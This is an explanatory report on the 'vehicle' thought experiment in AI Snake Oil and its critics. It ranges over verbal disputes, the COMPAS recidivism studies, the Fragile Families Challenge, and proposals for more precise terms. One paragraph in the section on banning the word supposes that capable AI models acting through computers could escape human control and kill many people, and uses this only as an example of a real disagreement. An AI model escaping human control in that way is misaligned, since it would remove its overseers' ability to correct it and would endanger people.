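# The "vehicle" analogy in AI Snake Oil: why one word for "AI" misleads

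## The thought experiment and where it came from

The vehicle analogy is a thought experiment about the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) that opens *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world whose people have only one word, "vehicle", for every means of transport, and they suggest that anyone who talks about AI is in much the same position. "AI" is an umbrella term for many things that may have little in common, and they attribute a good part of the public's confusion about the technology to this.

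Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and, when the book appeared, directed its Center for Information Technology Policy. Sayash Kapoor was then a doctoral student in the same department. He had earlier worked as a software engineer at Facebook where, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, he helped create AI for policing users' posts. Princeton University Press published the book for general readers on 24 September 2024, with the subtitle *What Artificial Intelligence Can Do, What It Can't, and How to Tell the Difference*. The first chapter is free to read online. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that they wrote this chapter last and took particular care over it because they knew far more people would read it than the rest.

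### A world with one word for transport

The *Princeton Alumni Weekly* printed the passage the day before the book's publication, in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024). It describes an alternate universe where people say "vehicle" when they mean a car, a bus, a bike, a spacecraft or anything else that gets them from one place to another, so their conversations are confusing.

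People in this imagined world argue furiously over whether vehicles are environmentally friendly, without realizing that one side is talking about bikes and the other about trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, the media focus on how vehicles have gotten faster, so people call their car dealer to ask when they can buy the faster models. (AI Snake Oil corrects this to "oops, vehicle dealer", since nobody in that world could say "car".) Fraudsters exploit customers' confusion about vehicle technology, and the vehicle trade is full of scams.

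Narayanan and Kapoor then tell the reader to replace "vehicle" with "artificial intelligence". They write that the result is "a pretty good description of the world we live in".

Other printings differ by a few words. In a shorter retelling for the Next Big Idea Club, a site where authors summarize their own books, Narayanan and Kapoor kept the quarrel about bikes and trucks but dropped the rocket and the dealer. They also replaced the imaginary fraudsters with real companies that "slap the AI label" on whatever they sell.

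Their first real example compares ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with the software that banks use to evaluate loan applicants. People call both AI, but the authors say they differ in how they work, what they are for, who uses them and how they fail, which are "all the ways that matter". Their remarks elsewhere supply the details. Anyone can ask ChatGPT a question and get a written answer, and when it goes wrong, the answer is often convincing but false. A bank uses the loan software to evaluate other people. The software relies on broad statistical patterns (people with jobs are more likely to repay, for instance), and when it goes wrong, it misjudges an applicant, who may be denied a loan.

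### The kinds of AI in the book

The authors' remedy is a better vocabulary, and most of the book's chapters follow from the distinctions they draw.

Generative AI produces content such as text, images, speech and music. It includes chatbots and image generators such as Dall-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which can make a photorealistic picture from a one-line description. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor called its progress "genuine and remarkable" but its products immature, unreliable and prone to misuse. They were broadly positive about it in the long run, though in the AI as Normal Technology FAQ they compared its release to giving everyone in the world a free buzzsaw.

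Predictive AI makes predictions about the future to guide decisions in the present. The opening pages give three examples: how many crimes an area will see tomorrow, how likely a machine is to fail in the next month, and how well a candidate will perform in a job. Only the hiring example concerns an individual person. The FAQ defines the term more narrowly, as AI that makes decisions about people based on predictions of their future behavior or outcomes.

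The difference between the two definitions affects how one should read the book's boldest claim, that predictive AI does not work today and probably never will. The authors base this claim on the difficulty of predicting human behavior, which is no reason to doubt a forecast about a pump. AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* acknowledges consistent progress in weather prediction but argues that this progress cannot carry over to predicting the course of a person's life or the success of a book or film. So the claim makes most sense with the narrower definition, or something close to it.

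Social media companies use content-moderation AI to look for posts that break their rules. A company can train a model to find the pattern in its human moderators' decisions on millions of posts. *AI Snake Oil* has a chapter on this kind of AI, which lists seven shortcomings. When *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), a companion for teachers, was written, platforms still relied mostly on models built for one kind of violation, such as hate speech. General-purpose models, such as large language models, which can each do many different tasks, had only a small role.

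The authors use "AI snake oil" to mean AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". The phrase borrows from the history of quack medicine. *AI Snake Oil*, an interview with the authors (Hendrix, 2024), begins with Clark Stanley, who is said to have cut open a live snake before a crowd at the 1893 exposition in Chicago, boiled it, skimmed off the fat and called the result a cure-all. Because of the word "cannot", a product that merely has faults today would not qualify as AI snake oil, though the authors sometimes soften the wording to "perhaps cannot". They find most AI snake oil among predictive tools. They also distinguish it from harmful AI, since some AI does harm precisely when it works well. Their example is face recognition used for mass surveillance.

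### The idea before the vehicles

Narayanan was making the argument about the word "AI" several years before he and Kapoor illustrated it with bikes and trucks. *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil* (Hulette, 2021) traces it to a talk he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in November 2019. His annotated slides, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, start with a company that claimed to assess a job applicant's personality from body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video. Narayanan called the product "an elaborate random number generator" and then asked why sensible people were buying such things.

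His answer, which he offered as a hypothesis, was that companies were exploiting the public's confusion about the umbrella term "AI". Some technologies under that name had made real and widely publicized progress, and companies put the same name on other kinds of products. As an example, he cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He called it a remarkable intellectual accomplishment that had "nothing in common" with a tool for predicting job performance. He made the umbrella term "Key point #1" when he summarized the talk on Twitter, in a thread that Murphy reproduces on his blog.

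Narayanan went on to sort applications of AI by the kind of task:

| Task | Some of his examples | His verdict in 2019 | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognizing songs and faces, reading medical scans, turning speech into text | Genuine, rapid progress | There is a right answer to learn from |
| Automating judgment | Detecting spam and hate speech, grading essays | Far from perfect, but improving | Reasonable people disagree about the right answer |
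| Predicting social outcomes | Who will reoffend, who will do well in a job, which children are at risk | Fundamentally dubious | Nobody can know the future |

He called this breakdown incomplete and crude but useful. It left out game playing, and therefore AlphaGo, his own example of a real advance. Most of the rest of the talk was about social outcomes. His main evidence was a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. They had 13,000 pieces of information about each family, but their best models hardly beat a simple formula that used four.

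The slides were meant for a small academic audience. AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* reports that they went viral on 19 November 2019, with tens of thousands of downloads and 2 million views of the accompanying tweets. Within two days Narayanan had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. He held off because he did not think he understood the subject well enough to write a book.

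Kapoor became involved through a course on the limits of prediction, which Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik in the fall of 2020. Nearly every attempt to forecast social life that the class examined had run into strong limits. The exception was a group of papers in which political scientists reported that AI far outperformed older statistical methods at predicting civil wars. Narayanan and Kapoor found errors in every paper that reported this advantage. After they corrected the errors, the AI did no better than 20-year-old methods. This work gave them much of their case against predictive AI. That case is separate from their case against the word "AI", but they have presented the two together since the talk.

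They began writing the book and started the newsletter in the middle of 2022. AI as Normal Technology's *A sneak peek into the book*, a post from that year, resembles the book's opening but doesn't use the analogy. It starts with DALL-E 2, an image generator whose picture of an astronaut riding a horse had spread widely that April. It then turns to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant would commit a crime if released before trial. They report that COMPAS predicts no better than a person's age and number of prior offenses do. Both systems can count as AI because they learn patterns from data, so they ask why AI is so good at making images and so bad at predicting crime. Their answer starts with the same sentence as the talk, that AI is an umbrella term.

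By then the argument had settled into a comparison between a celebrated AI system and a tool that scores people. The celebrated system changed with the news, from AlphaGo in 2019 to DALL-E 2 in 2022 and ChatGPT in the book. The scoring tool was first a hiring tool, then COMPAS, then the bank's loan software, all of which do much the same job. The vehicle analogy probably dates from 2023, since the authors wrote the introduction last and sent the publisher their first full manuscript that September.

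McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed a two-month study of topics as varied as neural networks, the use of language, the efficiency of calculations and creativity. John McCarthy, who chose the phrase, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that an earlier collection of papers with a deliberately modest title had drawn work he found pedestrian, so this time he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term from the start, used to group diverse problems in a way that would appeal to a funder.

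### The authors on their own analogy

About two years after ChatGPT's release, the interviewer in Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil* asked the authors whether using "AI" for generative AI, predictive AI and image recognition was really as bad as using "vehicle" for bikes, cars and spaceships. Kapoor replied that in everything people call AI, "the underlying technologies often have nothing to do with each other".

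That claim is stronger than the book's description of the technologies as "loosely related", and it fits awkwardly with the book's observation that DALL-E 2 and COMPAS both learn patterns from data. Its accuracy depends heavily on the word "often". Kapoor's explanation was mainly that generative AI had improved year after year for a decade, whereas predictive AI rests on tools that are decades old. He said that talking about the two in the same way confuses the public, and he blamed researchers and companies as well as journalists, some of whom had illustrated stories about "glorified Excel spreadsheets" with pictures of the Terminator.

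Narayanan returned to the book's example, saying that ChatGPT has very little in common with the AI a bank might use to calculate a credit score and that "we have to talk about them differently". He thought the public was focused on the wrong one, worrying about political disinformation or the end of humanity from generative AI while predictive AI was having by far the most impact on their lives.

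He also said in Princeton Engineering's interview that people tend to call a technology "AI" only while it is at the cutting edge and its effects on society are in doubt. Once it works really well, they take it for granted and stop using the name, as they have with spellcheck and autocomplete. New and doubtful technologies therefore make up a disproportionate share of what is called "AI" at any given time. The vehicle analogy doesn't capture this, because people still call a bike a vehicle however reliable it gets.

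## The argument: how one word causes three kinds of mistake

The vehicles passage contains an argument as well as a comparison. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. People use the word "AI" for many different technologies.
2. These technologies differ in how they work, what they are for, who uses them and how they fail.
3. Someone who hears "AI" often doesn't know which technology the speaker has in mind, and may not notice that there is any question about it.
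4. So people come to believe things about one technology that are true only of another.

Hardly anyone would deny step 1. Step 2 is a technical claim and partly a matter of degree. The argument depends mostly on step 3. In our world, "vehicle" covers both bikes and rockets, and nobody gets confused, because we also use the words "bike" and "rocket". Narrower words for AI exist too ("chatbot", "risk score"), so the claim must be that people don't know them or don't bother to use them. In the excerpt that Spike introduces, Narayanan and Kapoor write that most people "cannot yet fluently distinguish" the types of AI that can work from those that are snake oil. That sounds plausible, but they offer no survey or experiment there to support it.

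The scenes in the passage show three ways people can end up at step 4. The debate about the environment is a verbal dispute, meaning that the two sides disagree only because they mean different things by the same word. The customers who call the dealer credit one technology with the achievements of another. The scammers use the word to disguise fraud. A better vocabulary helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

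### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal. Its opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. The man does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing beside and behind it. Once people see this distinction, the dispute is resolved.

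Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. People are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, so he proposes a test that doesn't require them to, the "method of elimination". The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

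He tries the method mostly on philosophical questions such as free will. This report applies it to vehicles and AI, which neither he nor the book does.

If nobody may say "vehicle", one side has to say that a thing with two wheels and pedals burns no fuel, and the other that a ten-ton thing with a diesel engine burns a great deal. Each agrees with the other, so the quarrel ends. Chalmers allows an exception for languages with so few words that, once one is barred, speakers can no longer say what they disagree about. People in the imagined world have no words for bikes and trucks, but presumably they can still talk about wheels and diesel, so the exception doesn't apply.

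Barring the word "AI" may well resolve part of a dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If one person is thinking of loan software and the other of the most capable language models, they never really disagreed. But suppose both mean the most capable models. One believes that such models, once they can act on their own through computers, could escape human control and kill a great many people. The other believes that they will never be capable enough, or that ordinary safeguards would stop them. They still disagree without using the word "AI". Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure when another word looks suspect, so they could also bar "control" or "capable". That might narrow the dispute but probably wouldn't end it, because the two expect different things to happen.

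So the vehicle analogy resolves some disputes about AI but not others. Chalmers calls a mixture of the two a "partly verbal" dispute, and many public arguments about AI are probably of this type.

The same test can also expose false agreement, which the passage doesn't illustrate. Chalmers points out that two people may appear to agree only because they mean different things. Two legislators can both say "we must regulate AI" when one wants rules for hiring software and the other wants limits on training the largest models. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, applies the idea to AI by forbidding people to say "Artificial Intelligence" and asking them to describe what they expect to see, which may reveal that their expectations conflict.

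### Borrowed credit and cover for fraud

The people who call their dealer about faster models have reasoned roughly that vehicles have gotten faster, their dealer sells vehicles, and so their dealer will soon have faster ones. The same reasoning about AI is that AI has made astonishing progress, this hiring software is AI, and so this hiring software must be astonishing too. Logicians call this equivocation, because "AI" refers to a Go program or a chatbot in the first clause and to something else in the second.

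The inference is sometimes reasonable, because progress in one technology can spread to another. If the new rocket engine also fitted into a car, the customers' question to the dealer would have been sensible. The inference depends on step 2, and on whether the two technologies share the thing that improved. AI as Normal Technology, in the 2022 preview of the book, gives a reason not to credit other kinds of AI with the progress in Go. Go has clear rules, and a program can produce as much practice material as it needs by playing against itself. The maker of a hiring tool has no such rules and cannot run a million careers to see which ones turn out well. (The two kinds of AI may no longer be as separate as the book supposes.) The preview's example of a hiring tool, which it calls "basically a horoscope", comes from the company HireVue. According to the preview, HireVue used questions such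 as "Is your desk busy or minimal?" to infer applicants' personalities and predict how they would do in a job.

People can likewise blame one kind of AI for the failures of another. Someone who gets false information about an election from a chatbot may trust driverless cars less, with no better reason than the dealer's customers had.

In cases of fraud, the seller knows the claim is false. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the preview that the label helps to sell a product "even when it's humans behind the scenes", and that venture capitalists and corporate clients tend not to inspect companies' claims closely. Better vocabulary does little to protect these buyers. They can learn to ask whether a product is generative or predictive, but a dishonest seller can learn the same words just as quickly and give a false answer. Testing the product would protect them more. Narayanan and Kapoor also want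 companies to have to show that their systems work before anyone deploys them, which is a reasonable demand whether or not the term "AI" is misleading.

### Is AI reliable?

People do ask this question, and three systems in use in 2026 show how little sense it makes as it stands.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. By Waymo's count, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, though the gap was smaller. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026),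 the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the same cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so a record built up over years may not apply to the cars on the road today.

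Chatbots that answer questions about voting do much worse. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six popular chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every county in the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers to election questions from the preceding fall and winter and found that the chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

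COMPAS, the courts' risk tool, was right about 65% of the time in the best-known test of it.

Averaging these results would be pointless because they measure different things: crashes per mile, the rate of omissions in a document, and the share of correct guesses. The word "reliable" is nearly as loose as "AI", and under Chalmers's procedure we would bar it next. Even "Are Waymo's cars reliable?" has one answer for injuries per mile and another for construction zones, so splitting "AI" into its kinds is only the first step. Waymo's cars are also compared with human drivers, while the Post's figures have no such baseline and don't show how often a well-meaning neighbor would name the wrong candidate. The choice of baseline is also central to the dispute over predictive AI.

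### Does predictive AI work?

The book is most critical of predictive AI that makes forecasts about people, and much of the support for this criticism comes from two studies that are now several years old.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. COMPAS had by then assessed over a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offenses. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and after each answer they learned whether they were right. They averaged 62% accuracy, close to the 65% that COMPAS scored. The study also found that age and past convictions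 alone predict about as well as COMPAS, which has 137 features.

About 48% of the defendants in the data reoffended, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right about 52% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Narayanan and Kapoor describe criminal risk tools in general as "only slightly more accurate than randomly guessing", which is a harsh but not absurd description of COMPAS.

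Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated and extended the experiment, with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But they suspected that these conditions had made people look more accurate than they would be in practice, since a judge doesn't get a short list of five facts or find out right after each prediction whether the defendant reoffended. In three other datasets, people did worse than the tools. When predicting arrests for violent crime, which were much rarer, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and people who got no feedback were right 60% of the time.

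Predicting that none of these defendants would be arrested for a violent crime would match COMPAS's 89%, because only 11% were. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well people and tools ranked offenders by risk. In one group, 9% later returned to prison. The half of the group that participants judged riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with about 50% for a half chosen at random. The riskiest half according to LSI-R, another widely used risk tool, contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own statistical model contained 80%.

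These results weaken the claim that risk tools are no better than untrained people. They give less support to the claim that courts need sophisticated AI, because the best-performing method was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that is decades old. Both studies tested members of the public, so neither compared a tool with a judge.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the administrative office of the US courts, read Dressel and Farid as casting doubt on all statistical prediction tools as well as on COMPAS. If one test of one product did make readers doubt all such tools, it would be an example of blame spreading from one product to others because they are called by the same name.

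The other study is the competition from Narayanan's 2019 talk, the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, give the full results, and Narayanan is one of the co-authors. In 2017, 160 teams received data on 4,242 families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. They had to predict six things about the family when the child was 15: the child's grades and "grit", whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams could see the answers for half of the families. The organizers held back the rest for scoring, and used this measure:

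$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to family *i*, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average among the families whose answers the teams could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only slightly beat the simple model, which used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. That model did better than many of the teams.

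The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they tended to fail on the same families. That makes a lack of skill an unlikely explanation. The information they needed was probably missing from the data they had, or from any data. Salganik and colleagues caution that they tested six outcomes in one study of one group of people, and that other outcomes may be easier to predict. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* adds that scores for different outcomes are hard to compare, partly because eviction was much rarer (6% of families) than job training (23%).

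Later research is mixed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why such predictions fail, and concluded that the reasons may apply broadly. But *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models, working from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, predicted cognitive ability and education at least about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did. According to the paper, the result may not hold for pupils today. Still, it's a reason not to treat every forecast about a person as equally hopeless, and to see "predictive AI" as something of an umbrella term too.

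The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, accepts that these systems make mistakes but thinks the book draws the wrong conclusion from them. Someone has to decide who gets the last bed in intensive care, who gets parole and which of several hundred applicants gets the job. Every such decision involves a prediction, and if software doesn't make it, a person with moods and prejudices will. Inzlicht therefore argues that the software should be compared with human judgment, which he considers far worse. He adds that a biased program is easier to fix. When researchers found that a healthcare algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, they traced the fault to its use of past spending as a stand-in for need, and largely corrected it. "Good luck doing that with human decision-making", he writes. He also objects to the book's suggestion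 that lotteries could replace some predictions. The lottery would take place only after an initial selection, and Inzlicht replies that anyone who makes such a selection concedes some ability to predict.

He is right about the yardstick, and the results of Lin and colleagues support him. But much of his evidence concerns simple scoring rules that anyone could apply with a pencil, such as giving 25% of the weight to an applicant's grades. He then says that AI "builds on these algorithms" and makes them faster and, when well designed, less biased. That may be so, but the good record of simple rules is not evidence that a commercial product with 137 features works. Calling both "algorithms" hides the difference between them, as "vehicle" does at the dealership.

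One possible reply from the book is that the tools lack information that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants with the same age and record. One is remorseful, one is innocent, and one is eager to complete the crime. All three get the same score. This argument is weaker than others they make because it assumes that a judge could tell the three apart. Lin and colleagues list a defendant's demeanor among the things that may bias human predictions.

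Their stronger argument is that adopting a tool changes more than the accuracy of the guesses. Designers of a system for allocating donated kidneys considered giving priority to the patients who would live longest after a transplant. This would have moved patients whose kidneys failed young up the list, giving people a reason to neglect their kidneys. The designers dropped the idea after consulting patients and doctors. Inzlicht says people game human decisions too, and mentions a friend who wore fake glasses to a job interview, but the glasses did her no harm. The authors also describe an 85-year-old woman whose insurer relied on a prediction that she would be ready to leave care after 17 days. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but the payments stopped. A human assessor could have made the same bad guess in advance. The authors object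 that automation saves money by removing the person who might have looked at her again and changed the decision.

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to compare a complex model with a simple one as well as with experts. Inzlicht's comparison leaves out the simple model. COMPAS might beat an untrained person and still do no better than a formula that uses two facts. In that case, Inzlicht would be right that courts should use a statistical rule, and the authors would be right that courts shouldn't buy COMPAS.

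Inzlicht could make this objection and still accept all four steps of the argument about the word, because none of them concerns which technologies work. He states his objection in the book's own vocabulary, as a defense of predictive AI, so nobody could mistake it for a defense of chatbots. Even if the word "AI" were banned, he would still disagree with the book about whether a parole board should consult a statistical score. Someone could also consistently believe that COMPAS should never have been used in court and that the word "AI" is harmless.

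## How writers on AI hype have used the analogy

Several reviewers and bloggers have retold the vehicles passage since 2024, and they mostly accept its point that using one word for "AI" misleads. Some use the passage to criticize the companies that sell AI, and others use it to ask for better terms. Policy writers have reached much the same view without mentioning vehicles, and so has Bender, whose version is the most radical.

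### Blaming the companies

In the analogy's imagined world, nobody is to blame for the shortage of words, and fraudsters merely take advantage of it. Edward Ongweso Jr. blames the tech industry in *AI Scams Are the Point*, his 2024 review of the book in The New Republic. Before retelling the analogy, he writes that the industry has trained the public to say "AI" for wildly different systems: software that underpays Uber drivers, claims to predict crime, falsely accuses migrants of welfare fraud, or writes passable sentences.

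He doesn't show how this training happened, and it can't be the full explanation, because academics coined the name long before there was an industry. His main complaint is that the book neglects the question of who controls AI and to what ends. Even if everybody learned to tell the types of AI apart, he argues, police departments and border forces would still buy predictive software because it suits their purposes "regardless of whether it works or not". He finds the same gap in the book's history of the field, which presents the Perceptron, an early neural network, as an episode in a cycle of hype. The book barely hints that the US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine in 1958, or that the CIA used it from 1960 to 1964 to identify military targets.

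The analogy fits customers better than people who are subject to an algorithm's decisions. People who call the vehicle dealer want something that works, and better words would help them. But a welfare claimant whom an algorithm has flagged for fraud gains little from knowing that it is "predictive AI" unless she can also challenge the decision.

The social scientist Dave Karpf, in *On "Trusting the Data" and the specter of AI-induced decision paralysis*, quotes the passage in full and calls "AI" a "branding mechanism". His example is the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared for work on predicting the structure of proteins. Karpf asks sarcastically whether ChatGPT will soon solve all of physics, since one type of AI is already winning chemistry prizes. This is the same mistake as in the call to the vehicle dealer. The inference would be bad even if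 chatbots did go on to solve problems in physics, because the success of a program built to predict protein shapes is very little evidence of what chatbots can do.

Karpf also argues that predictive AI is "just a rebrand" of the "big data" boom of 10 to 15 years earlier. Critics such as Cathy O'Neil and Virginia Eubanks had already documented its problems, including bad data and predictions too unreliable to use without a human check. The words "artificial intelligence" don't appear in Karpf's 2016 book on how activist groups use data, because people weren't calling it that. If he is right, sellers can also use the umbrella term to distance an old product from its bad reputation, much as a dealer could start selling cars notorious for their brakes as "vehicles". The vehicles passage leaves out this use of the term.

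But Karpf then says that when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes grand claims about future AI, he is relabeling the same old snake oil. OpenAI became known for chatbots and image generators, which O'Neil and Eubanks were not writing about. Karpf is using the bad record of one kind of AI as evidence against another, about a page after quoting a warning against doing that.

### Asking for better words

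Boulter (2026), in *Review of AI Snake Oil*, connects the analogy to an older idea about language. In 1988 the German linguist Uwe Pörksen described "plastic words", which begin in ordinary speech, pass into a science, and then return to ordinary speech with an air of expertise and no exact meaning. Pörksen identified thirty or forty of them, and Boulter suggests "identity", "management", "progress" and "resource" as examples. Such words replace more precise ones, and the more common they become, the less anybody notices. Boulter says that Narayanan and Kapoor have in effect proposed adding "AI" to the list.

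Pörksen's idea doesn't fit "artificial intelligence" perfectly, because scientists invented the phrase and only "intelligence" has passed from everyday language into science and back. But it helps explain why sellers want the "AI" label so badly, which the vehicle analogy doesn't. "AI" sounds impressive before anyone has asked what the product does, whereas nobody is impressed to hear that something is a vehicle.

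Boulter criticizes the book for ignoring how AI may discourage slow, critical thinking, especially among the young. He writes "AI" but presumably means chatbots, since the complaint can hardly apply to a spam filter or a bank's loan software.

The Polish sociologist Remigiusz Żulicki (2025) uses the analogy in *Sztuczna inteligencja jako olej z węża, prognozowanie przeszłości* ("Artificial intelligence as snake oil, predicting the past"), which has a subtitle to the effect that a bicycle is not a space shuttle. He writes that debates about how AI will change jobs or education make about as much sense as discussing whether vehicles as such are good for the environment. Different kinds of AI do affect jobs in different ways. A chatbot may take over part of an office worker's job, while a hiring tool affects who gets hired. But Żulicki is a little hard on the question, since it is sensible to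 add up the emissions of all vehicles, and an economist could do the same for AI's effects on employment after measuring each kind separately.

He uses the phrase "predicting the past" in his title to explain why generative AI succeeds where predictive AI fails. A chatbot predicts the next word in the sort of text that people have already written, while a risk tool has to predict what somebody will do next year.

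Alexa Steinbrueck (2026), in *Talking about ‘AI’*, extends the analogy furthest by matching types of AI to specific vehicles. Her bicycles are small models that run on a device without an internet connection, such as those that recognize a phone's owner or detect when an elderly person has fallen. Her aircraft are general-purpose models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take enormous amounts of money and energy to build. She sorts AI by size and cost, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor sort it by purpose. Neither of these categories fits a bank's loan software, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of something utterly unlike ChatGPT.

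She gives it a place in a separate list of six distinctions, which she addresses particularly to journalists:

1. Say "generative AI" if that is what you mean.
2. Within generative AI, distinguish general-purpose models, language models and agents, which can operate programs and accounts on a user's behalf.
3. Call software that decides on loans or job applications an "automated decision-making system".
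4. Call the bicycles "edge AI".
5. Distinguish a product from the technology inside it.
6. Ask whether the thing is AI at all. A tool that synchronizes calendars may just follow rules that a programmer wrote.

The fifth is especially useful, and the division into predictive and generative AI doesn't provide it. Steinbrueck points out that a chatbot's flattering tone and the storage of users' conversations both result from how a company designs the product. Someone who objects to either has a complaint against the company, which could change both while keeping the same kind of language model.

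She also says we should regard the failure to distinguish types of AI as "deliberate misdirection". That seems too strong. She herself remarks that even specialists can't agree on a definition, so much of the confusion must be honest.

Dahlgren, in *AI is not AI is not AI*, quotes the thought experiment in asking for more specific terms for both narrow and very powerful systems. Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, finds the book's two main categories useful but would be tempted to divide predictive AI further, because a simple automated rule is very different from a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. He also notes that people use "AI" too broadly, as when businesses sell simple decision rules as AI, and too narrowly, as when they use it only for generative AI. Steinbrueck quotes her colleague Daniel Leufer's advice to be as specific as the point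 you are making requires.

### Making policy for each kind

In *The myth of the monolith*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Kerry and Mishra (2025) tried to show how much the word "AI" covers. They collected data on more than 20,000 tasks from Papers with Code, a website that tracked which models scored best on which tests, and sorted the tasks into domains and subdomains. The tasks range from predicting molecular properties to sharpening video and generating speech in several languages, and language models cover only part of that range.

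They conclude that governments should treat AI as several technologies, with separate strategies for different sectors and support for many types of model. A system that predicts how proteins fold carries different risks from one that writes text, and it needs different tests. They also worry that a national plan built around language models can crowd out investment in robotics or computer vision.

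However, their map classifies tasks, and one system may perform many tasks. In terms of the analogy, they have listed journeys rather than vehicles. Kerry and Mishra themselves report that generative tools are "rapidly absorbing" work that companies used to give to specialized systems, including medical imaging and fraud detection. They reply that the generative tool is often a front end, and specialized AI still does the work behind it.

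*LLMs in the Real World* (2026) makes a similar case about language technology for emergencies. Translation software and a chatbot both process language, and calling both "AI" encourages people to believe they have the same capabilities, costs and problems.

A new word can also make the problem worse. In September 2026, President Trump proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the most advanced AI be called "super intelligence". In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) objects that such terms distort people's understanding and misdirect their concern. The proposed name covers fewer systems than "AI" does, but it also includes a claim about how intelligent they are.

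The most detailed of these arguments concerns the armed forces. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, divide "military AI" into four groups:

| Group | What the systems do | Example | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analyze intelligence, suggest targets | Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by the threat they seem to pose | Mistaken identity; people who leave the decision to the software |
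| Autonomous targeting | Select and attack targets, alone or in swarms | Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock on to a target by itself in an emergency | Whether the weapon is reliable and predictable |
| Process optimization | Plan repairs, refuel aircraft, play war games | PANDA, which helps the US Air Force to plan maintenance | Mostly technical, such as gaps in the data |
| Bureaucracy | Search regulations, draft emails and reports | GAMECHANGER, which searches US defense policies | Invented or altered text; security |

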